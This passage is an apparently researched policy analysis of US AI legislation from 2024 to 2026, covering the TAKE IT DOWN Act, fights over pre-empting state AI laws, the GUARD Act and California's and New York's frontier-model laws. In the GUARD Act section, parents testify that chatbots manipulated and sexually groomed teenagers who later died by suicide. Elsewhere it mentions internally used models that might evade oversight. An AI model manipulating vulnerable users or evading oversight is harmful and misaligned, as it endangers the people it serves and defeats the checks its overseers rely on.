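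Companies that develop AI gave up even less. IBM praised the bill for creating liability "for people who distribute" the images. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it "the right approach to regulating AI" because it was bipartisan and tailored. But in July 2026, Musk's xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which, like the EU's ban, regulates the tools themselves. The suit may have merit. Masnick (2026), a critic of Musk, argued in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the ban was so broad that it clearly violated free speech.

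Unlike Yandle's bootleggers, who wanted a law that made them money, these companies mostly seem to have wanted one that cost them little. Endorsing it also let them be seen supporting victims whom their platforms had often failed. Their endorsements are therefore weak evidence that they would accept rules on their models.

### Wrongful removal and selective enforcement

Critics of the removal rule mostly agreed that the images do serious harm. The legal scholar Jess Miers called them "a serious and gendered harm" and the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" (Miers, 2025, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*). The incentives support her concern, because a platform risks a fine for leaving up an unlawful image but almost nothing for removing a lawful one, so the safe choice is to remove whatever anyone reports. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital rights group, predicted that services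 would rely on automated filters that also catch news reporting. It added that encrypted messaging providers might abandon encryption because they cannot see the content they might have to remove.

Congress could have closed two gaps in the Act without giving up the 48-hour removal deadline. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the crimes but not to the removal rule. The Act also gives people who posted a picture no way to contest its removal. American copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets users object and penalises knowingly false claims.

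Some advocates for victims also had doubts. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long campaigned for a federal criminal ban, welcomed that part of the Act but thought the removal rule was open to misuse and likely to backfire on victims. It warned that platforms on good terms with the administration might feel free to ignore removal requests. Trump had recently dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and Democrats on the House committee offered an amendment to reinstate them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025). Trump added to the worry when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was.

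Cruz's main reply drew on Berry's experience. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, he argued that nobody should need a senator's phone call to get such an image removed. This is a strong argument against relying on platforms to act voluntarily, but it does not address false requests or political favouritism. The sponsors did include some protections for speech in the criminal provisions, such as the public-concern exception and the test of whether a forgery looks real. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws, but those laws had no comparable removal rule, so the rulings offer little evidence of whether the Act's rule would survive a challenge.

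### Letters to platforms, prison for a user

The FTC began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies, including Meta, Apple, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline, according to the FTC (2026). The letter to X is weak evidence against the fear that the agency would favour the company, since a reminder imposes no penalty.

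The agency next wrote to 12 nudification sites and threatened legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The sites allegedly had no process for requesting removal. In principle, a site could add a request form and remove images when victims asked, but continue to generate nude images from people's photographs. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints about platforms that miss the deadline. The agency does not appear to have sued or fined any platform by then. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that enforcement would cost the agency only $4 million over 2025–2030 (CBO, 2025).

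Prosecutors could start a year earlier and have achieved more so far. James Strahler, an Ohio man who had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made images, pleaded guilty in April 2026 in what prosecutors believe was the first conviction under the Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that term must reflect his other crimes, cyberstalking and making obscene images of children, because the Act's maximum is far lower.

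In May, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men who allegedly posted hundreds of albums of deepfakes showing a total of about 140 women (Justice Department, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). In June, acting on a tip from Italian police, federal agents seized two web domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of fake images of famous women (Justice Department, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). None of these cases was brought against a company for building the software used to make the images.

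### What it did to frontier oversight

Passing the Act took little time that Congress could have spent on a bill about frontier AI models. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the recorded vote when nobody objects. The bill's history shows no committee dropping work on frontier models to make room for it.

In 2024 the Commerce Committee also approved S. 3312, which would have made "critical-impact" AI organisations certify that they met new testing standards (CBO, 2024), but the bill never became law. It was only a partial forerunner of frontier regulation, because it defined its category by how people use AI, not by how capable a model is. It also put duties on companies, which explains its failure at least as well as any shortage of time. The Kids Online Safety Act, another child-protection bill, was the measure that most clearly lost a place to the TAKE IT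 DOWN Act, when Guthrie's committee refused to combine the two.

There is some evidence of support building. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), which works on AI policy more widely, helped to lead a coalition letter for the Act, so some of the Act's allies were not specialists in sexual abuse. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating the catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader. The Independent had described Cruz and Klobuchar as rarely on the same side, and their shared success may have made it easier for them to bargain again. But all three might well have negotiated the bill without the Act, because Cruz now chairs the committee responsible for the subject, and Klobuchar and Thune had introduced S. 3312 together in 2023, before Cruz's office had replied to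 Berry's mother.

The Act's legal method, removal on request, is also hard to reuse. It works only after a harm has happened and only if someone can undo part of it, whereas a law against engineered pandemics has to work before the harm happens.

Stan also reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session scheduled before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. This looks more like crowding out than anything in the TAKE IT DOWN Act's history, although it concerned later bills. In September Cruz said the committee might hold a session after all, so the cancellation may have delayed the frontier bill by only a few weeks.

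## The fight in Congress over overriding state AI laws, 2025–2026

Three days after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Act's lead Senate sponsor, took up the ban in the Senate, which rejected it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The ban would have covered state laws on frontier models, deepfakes and chatbots, so people who fought it to protect children also protected frontier-model laws. This is probably the clearest American case of support building.

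Supporters of pre-emption then tried to separate child safety laws from other AI laws. Trump exempted child safety from a plan to override state AI laws, and the White House later offered to back children's bills if Congress agreed to pre-emption. In the summer of 2026, Cruz postponed committee work on a federal bill on frontier AI while his committee advanced several children's bills.

### The moratorium

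The House added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill, that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models and AI systems. Pfefferkorn (2025) points out in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* that the House version had no exemption for child safety.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies, especially start-ups. This argument has some force for rules on how to build a model, since a developer cannot easily train one version for California and another for Texas. It has less force for rules on how a chatbot treats teenagers, because online services already adjust their products to local law. The moratorium also included no national rules to replace the state ones.

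A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans did not need any Democratic votes. But they held 53 of the 100 seats and could lose only three of their own members. Cruz tied the Senate version to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain.

### Who opposed it

The opponents wanted to protect quite different state laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, whose offices enforce many of these laws, wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the House text. In Texas, one critic told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the state would no longer be able to protect children from "deepfake AI child pornography".

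Artists and children's groups had an ally in Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She had also spent years trying to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. Axios (2025) named Tennessee's AI laws and her campaign for children's legislation as her main reasons for opposing the ban.

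AI safety groups brought a different argument to the same Republicans. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas non-profit, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming, Newsmax and other sites to remind conservatives that politicians on their own side, including Cruz, had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue". It is unclear whether the campaign changed any votes, and Blackburn did not mention catastrophic risk in her public reasons.

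### A compromise that lasted a day

On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws that protect children online or people's names, images and likenesses. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn dropped her plan to strip the ban from the bill and welcomed the exemption for "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". The deal also exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

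To qualify for the exemption, a state would have to prove that its law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Axios, 2025). Almost any useful child-safety rule burdens an AI system somehow. If a state required chatbots to detect suicidal users, for example, a company could argue that this cost too much or made the product worse, and the state would have to prove otherwise before it could enforce the rule.

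Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the deal did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" and called the ban "Section 230 on steroids", IAPP reported. On Monday evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal. She said the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed national ones such as KOSA. She and Cantwell then sponsored the amendment that removed the ban, and the Senate adopted it early on Tuesday.

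The 99–1 vote exaggerates how much senators cared about state AI laws. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters of the ban had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The previous day's events are more informative. The reasons Blackburn gave before the vote were mainly about children and artists. Cruz had rewritten the ban to win her over, so he evidently thought her vote was worth a large concession.

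The compromise also suggests that child-safety campaigners will not always protect frontier AI laws. For about a day, Blackburn agreed to a five-year ban on other state AI rules, including those on catastrophic risk, in exchange for a carve-out for children and artists. The deal broke down because the carve-out was badly worded. Clearer wording might have kept her support, but other Republicans also disliked the ban and might still have defeated it.

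The moratorium's collapse quickly helped frontier legislation. Biometric Update reported that California lawmakers saw a narrow window to act and sent Governor Newsom SB 53 on frontier models and SB 243 on chatbots. Children's bills in Congress did worse. At the end of July, Cruz's committee had still not taken up KOSA, and Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025) described a "messy fallout" between Cruz and Blackburn, the bill's lead sponsor. Cruz said he remained committed to the bill, and in September he insisted that the moratorium was "not at all dead".

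### Bereaved parents and the GUARD Act

Parents of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. They included Matthew Raine, the father of Adam Raine, and Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died in 2024. Garcia said her son had "spent his last months being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", K-12 Dive reported.

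Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the subcommittee, introduced the GUARD Act the following month. The bill would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require all chatbots to make clear that they are not human or licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves or commit violence.

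The full Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Parents watched from the audience, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Hawley told Fox News that the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Civil liberties groups also objected, mainly to language they considered too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*.

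The GUARD Act would burden AI companies much more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since it would restrict what they may offer and expose them to prosecution. The industry's opposition fits the pattern of companies backing laws to protect victims when the duties fall mostly on others. A unanimous committee vote did not make the bill law, and identifiable victims were not enough to get a burdensome bill through Congress quickly.

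The bill is also poor evidence that children's issues took congressional time away from frontier models. It went through the Judiciary Committee, while Cruz's Commerce Committee handled the main frontier bill. Hawley was working on both subjects. Two weeks after the hearing, he and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who was also KOSA's lead Democratic sponsor, introduced a bill to require government testing of the most advanced AI systems before release.

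### The December 2025 order

Congress had not banned state AI laws, so Trump tried to limit them by executive order. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, a draft leaked in November was more combative than the final order and had no exemptions from pre-emption. The order he signed on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), exempted child safety from part of the plan.

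An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

- **Lawsuits (section 3):** the attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **A list of targets (section 4):** the Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws.
- **Money (section 5):** states with laws on that list lose access to some federal broadband funding.
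- **Federal rules (sections 6 and 7):** the Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the FTC explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws on what AI models produce.
- **Legislation (section 8):** two White House advisers draft a recommendation to Congress for a national framework that pre-empts conflicting state laws.

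Section 8(b) limits the last item. The advisers may not propose overriding lawful state AI laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (with an exception for general permitting reforms), or on the state's own purchase and use of AI. The list of exempt topics ends with "other topics as shall be determined".

The order's text does not apply these exemptions to the lawsuits, the list of targets or the funding conditions. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* therefore argues that the order breaks the administration's promise to spare laws protecting children. Based on the wording alone, this reading is more convincing.

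Pfefferkorn calls the order "very bad" but expected agencies to respect the exemption throughout. Most state laws on AI-made abuse images punish the people who create them, so they hardly affect AI companies, and suing a state over child protection would be politically disastrous. A state legislative staffer had told her, "Nobody objects to trying to protect children." She thought even a state ban on chatbots giving minors accurate information about suicide methods would probably be safe, although it would require a model to withhold truthful answers.

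### What the carve-out left exposed

Frontier laws had no such protection. SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, so a federal reporting and disclosure standard could replace it. The order also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, and a developer could make that argument against a law like SB 53. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI was even more exposed, because the order criticised it by name.

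Pfefferkorn also described how exempting child safety laws could make things worse for other state AI laws. Dozens of states had laws on AI-made abuse images, and the officials carrying out the order had limited time. With those laws exempt, they could concentrate on the few broad governance laws in states such as California and Colorado. This is an unusual form of crowding out, because the exemption gave opponents of frontier laws more time to attack them, even though child safety itself did not use up anyone's attention.

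The prediction about staff time was made within weeks of the order, and testing it would require a list of the task force's cases. Still, the change from the leaked November draft to the signed December order is good evidence about the relative political strength of child safety and catastrophic risk. Someone persuaded the White House to exempt the first but not the second. The September hearing may have helped, but the two texts do not show who argued for the change.

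### Children's bills in exchange for pre-emption

The White House published its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026. They were non-binding and covered child safety, free speech, innovation, workers' skills and "targeted" pre-emption (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the White House asked Congress to override state laws that regulate the development of AI. Laws on frontier models mostly concern development, while laws on abuse images and companion chatbots mostly concern what happens once people use a product.

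The same distinction is central to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on its use or deployment. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

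In exchange, the draft would create national duties much like those in SB 53, with the same thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, explain how they protect their models from theft, and manage the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

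Most AI safety groups quoted at the time did not favour this deal, even though a national law would protect people in states that have no frontier law. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by states into a maximum. ARI had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed pre-emption, partly because states had done more on child safety.

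Blackburn meanwhile negotiated a different trade with the White House. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the package would override some state AI laws in exchange for the Senate's version of KOSA, age-verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice and appearance. The override would last three years, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Blackburn's office said the package would not override every state law on AI or child safety.

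In June the White House invited conservative groups that campaign on children's issues and sexual exploitation to discuss the legislation. They included the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. RAINN, which had campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, also attended. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, officials met separately with industry, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

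Meta then dropped its opposition to KOSA, according to Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposed the bill. In a statement quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, the group linked the change to reports that KOSA would come with pre-emption and a bill on app stores, both of which Meta had lobbied for. If that is right, Meta was close to being one of Yandle's bootleggers, who support regulation because they gain from it.

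The children's groups had more to lose from pre-emption. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that they were uncomfortable with overriding state laws and that White House factions disagreed about how broad the pre-emption should be. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted a conservative leader who had doubts about the compromise and said this was the White House's "last shot" at winning over populists who distrust big technology companies.

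The House made the trade even harder at the end of June by passing its own children's package, the KIDS Act, without the duty of care that Blackburn considered essential. Duball (2026) reports in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on 20 July but did not endorse her package.

| Proposal | Length of pre-emption | State child-safety laws | State frontier laws | What happened |
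|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | 10 years | No exemption | Blocked | Senate rejected the ban |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | 5 years | Exempt if not an "undue or disproportionate burden" | Blocked | Blackburn withdrew after a day |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Not set | Exempt from the proposed legislation | No exemption | Led to the March 2026 recommendations |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws on use and deployment stay | Replaced by a federal standard | Released as a discussion draft |
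| Blackburn–White House package, summer 2026 | Reportedly 3 years | Some stay; Congress would add KOSA | Some state AI laws overridden | No presidential endorsement in July |

### Federal action on frontier models

The executive branch acted on frontier models without waiting for Congress. In early June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary testing before release. The same month, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of the company's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department restored limited access to one model, Mythos 5, on 26 June, Tech Policy Press reported.

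Members of Congress offered several bills in July, as companies were disclosing security incidents involving their AI agents. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

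The most promising effort was the Senate negotiation between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. In September, Stan reported its terms, citing Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

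A power to block a release goes well beyond SB 53 or the Obernolte–Trahan draft, so a state might reasonably have given up its own law for this bill. The negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Cantwell, whose support would matter in committee, raised concerns of her own on 9 September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider dispute about how far the bill should go.

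KOSA also rests on a duty of care, and Cruz's committee was responsible for both bills. This may be a case of support building, since senators who had spent years defending a duty of care for platforms may have found one for AI developers easier to accept. But duties of care have long been common in American law, so the negotiators could easily have chosen one without thinking of child safety.

### The session Cruz called off

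Stan reports that Cruz, the committee chair, cancelled the pre-recess session on the frontier bill to focus on child safety, which would mean he gave the bill's time to another subject. But Stan paraphrases Cruz's reason, and other reports suggest a more complicated story.

On 12 May, Cruz promised families and campaigners at the Capitol that his committee would advance KOSA and other children's bills, though he set no date. "If we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids," he said, according to The Washington Times (2026). By 21 July, the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left in the year, Duball reported. Cruz was reportedly considering 29 July for a session on AI bills but had not officially scheduled one.

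Cruz said on 21 July that he intended to take up Blackburn's combined package on children and pre-emption if she introduced it. NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, thought this package and a bill on college athletes' rights to profit from their names and images could delay the committee's session past July.

The frontier bill was not ready either. On 30 July Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). A few days later the newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly wrote that Cruz had confirmed the delay because senators were still negotiating mandatory safety testing, government oversight and duties to reduce risk. Another outlet, Legis1, described dealing with children's issues first as a deliberate strategy. Both accounts may be right, since a chair has reason to take up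 a finished bill before an unfinished one.

On 5 August the committee advanced four children's bills: KOSA; the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent before a minor opens a chatbot account; a bill to ban advertising to minors through chatbots; and a bill to order a study of AI toys. Parents held up pictures of their dead children, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. The same day, the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups complained that the package set no enforceable federal rules on transparency or discrimination for people of all ages. The groups were describing something close to crowding out, but they wanted civil rights and privacy covered, not catastrophic risk.

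The children's bills do not seem to be the only reason the frontier bill was delayed. Child safety was no longer holding it up by 16 September, when the committee met and instead advanced Cruz's bill on "jawboning", or government pressure on companies over speech, as Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reported.

On 29 September Cruz gave a different explanation from the one attributed to him in August. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He added that he was frustrated and that any committee session would have to wait until after the November election. Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before then. The same day, AI company executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with Trump, which may have reduced the pressure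 for a law.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills around the end of September. Warner promised to keep pushing after an objection stopped his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On 30 September, Cruz also blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes of themselves, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by fast track, but objections now blocked that route for both victims' bills and frontier AI bills.

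Relations on the committee were still poor after the election. On 18 November the committee advanced twelve bills in a session that Democrats boycotted, their second boycott in that Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* (2026). That was a bad setting for a bill whose authors had insisted on bipartisan agreement.

### Lost committee time and surviving state laws

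The cancelled session delayed the frontier bill by at most a few weeks, from late July until the committee returned in September, and the negotiators had not agreed on a text at either date. The cancellation is still the best sign of crowding out in Congress, because the chair reportedly gave child safety as his reason, but it is weak evidence that the bill would otherwise have passed.

The moratorium's defeat had a larger effect. A ten-year ban would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 until the mid-2030s, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to pass frontier laws at all. Attorneys general, artists, state legislators and AI safety groups worked against it alongside child-safety campaigners, and it might have failed even without the children's issue. But the senator whose agreement Cruz had sought withdrew it the evening before the vote, mainly over protection for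 children and artists.

The cancelled session and the moratorium also have different effects on frontier oversight. The Senate's frontier bill would have overridden state AI laws and created a national power to block dangerous models. Each month of delay postponed that power but left SB 53 in force. Whether someone regrets or welcomes the delay may depend on how strong a law they expect Congress to write.

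Children's groups still objected to pre-emption in June 2026, when the White House was offering them KOSA in return, so their resistance went beyond one badly drafted clause in 2025. They would have less reason to object to a proposal like the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which overrides laws on how companies develop models but leaves most children's laws in place. Defenders of state frontier laws would then have to rely much more on their own supporters.

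## State laws on frontier models: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The state frontier laws that survived the fight over the moratorium are much milder than Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which started the trend. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish how they deal with such risks. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) to resemble SB 53.

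Children's and parents' groups supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, although neither bill was about children. Newsom's decisions give mixed evidence on whether child protection and deepfakes crowded out frontier risks. He signed laws on both topics in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047, and he mentioned his record on "specific, known risks" in the veto message. In 2025 he signed SB 53 and vetoed the stricter of two chatbot bills meant to protect children.

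### What each bill required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The text changed several times. The June 2024 version would have required a developer to protect a model against theft and misuse before starting to train it, write a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and any modified versions the developer still controlled (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2024). The committee assured open-source programmers, who had feared a built-in kill switch, that the shutdown duty did not cover copies they had downloaded.

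SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk remained after safeguards. Outside auditors would have checked compliance from 2028. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for repeat violations.

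The committee called these requirements "not onerous", partly because the companies claimed to be doing similar assessments already. That was fair about the assessments, but a company doesn't risk a fine for getting a voluntary assessment wrong.

SB 53 places its strictest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it measures catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model and protects the model from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. For models it uses only internally, it must send confidential summaries of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law has no shutdown requirement, release ban or compulsory audit.

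Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting dangers. Legislators removed contractors from that protection late in the process, which excluded many of the outside testers companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The law sets no minimum quality for a framework, so a company that publishes a weak one and follows it can comply. The main pressure comes from publication, because journalists, rivals and regulators can compare companies' frameworks.

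New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act, a tougher bill, in June 2025, after Newsom's veto and before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

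| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the strictest duties | Computing used and its cost | Computing used, plus revenue above $500 million | Mainly computing | Revenue above $500 million |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of training computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
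| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of training computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed on condition of changes | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sets out the cuts to the fines. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists New York's additions to California's approach on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. The most important may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's legislators had removed their attorney general's power to change who is covered and left a state department to make recommendations. New York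 can therefore add detail to its law without passing another bill, which California mostly cannot do.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers. Audits were one of the main provisions that SB 53 had lost.

### Who backed and fought the Californian bills

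| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Encode |
| Unions in favour | State labour federation; unions of service workers, actors, food workers and ironworkers | State labour federation; service workers; a council of ironworkers |
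| Children's and parents' groups in favour | ParentsTogether Action | ParentsTogether Action, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Children's Advocacy Institute and others |
| Anthropic | More supportive after amendments | In favour |
| OpenAI | Against | Lobbied against it, but not on the committee's list of opponents |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress against | Chamber of Progress and others against; California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet against unless amended |

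Linklaters' *A delicate balance* reports that OpenAI argued SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its suggested amendments.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. In a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, the company argued that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and its main rivals already followed, and that competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back on safety. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the bill, since it would cost the company little and would stop rivals from saving money by dropping the same work. This interest was much weaker than that of Yandle's bootleggers, because the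 bill did not shut any rival out of the market.

The committee's list of opponents can leave out companies that lobbied against a bill. It does not include OpenAI, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against SB 53. Kim (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 opposing any AI rules that could drive start-ups out of California. Trade associations could make the public case against the bill, so individual companies had less need to register their own opposition.

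Three of those associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that SB 53 focused on large companies even though a smaller one, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could build an equally dangerous model. Newsom's expert working group had made the same point. The argument is a good one about risk, but acting on it would have extended the bill's strictest duties to more companies, while most of the associations' other requests would have weakened the bill.

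Two New York Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the RAISE Act. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of the Act after Hochul signed it with the promised changes, and both asked Congress for a national law.

### Why parents and unions joined in

Supporters of the frontier bills had no victim like Adam Raine or Elliston Berry to cite, so some pointed to the history of social media instead. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, wrote to Newsom that parents were always "playing catch up" with threats to their children and that SB 1047 was a rare chance to act before the worst happened. A year later, a coalition including the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California told Newsom that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to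 sign California’s AI bill*.

Here a shared argument built support for the bill. The argument was that social media's harm to children showed that governments wait too long to act, and that this was true of any new technology, including one that had not yet caused the harms the bill described. The argument has a weakness, since social media's harms to children became visible only after millions of people had used it for years, while SB 1047 dealt with sudden disasters. But it gave parents' groups a reason to care about a bill that did not mention their usual subject.

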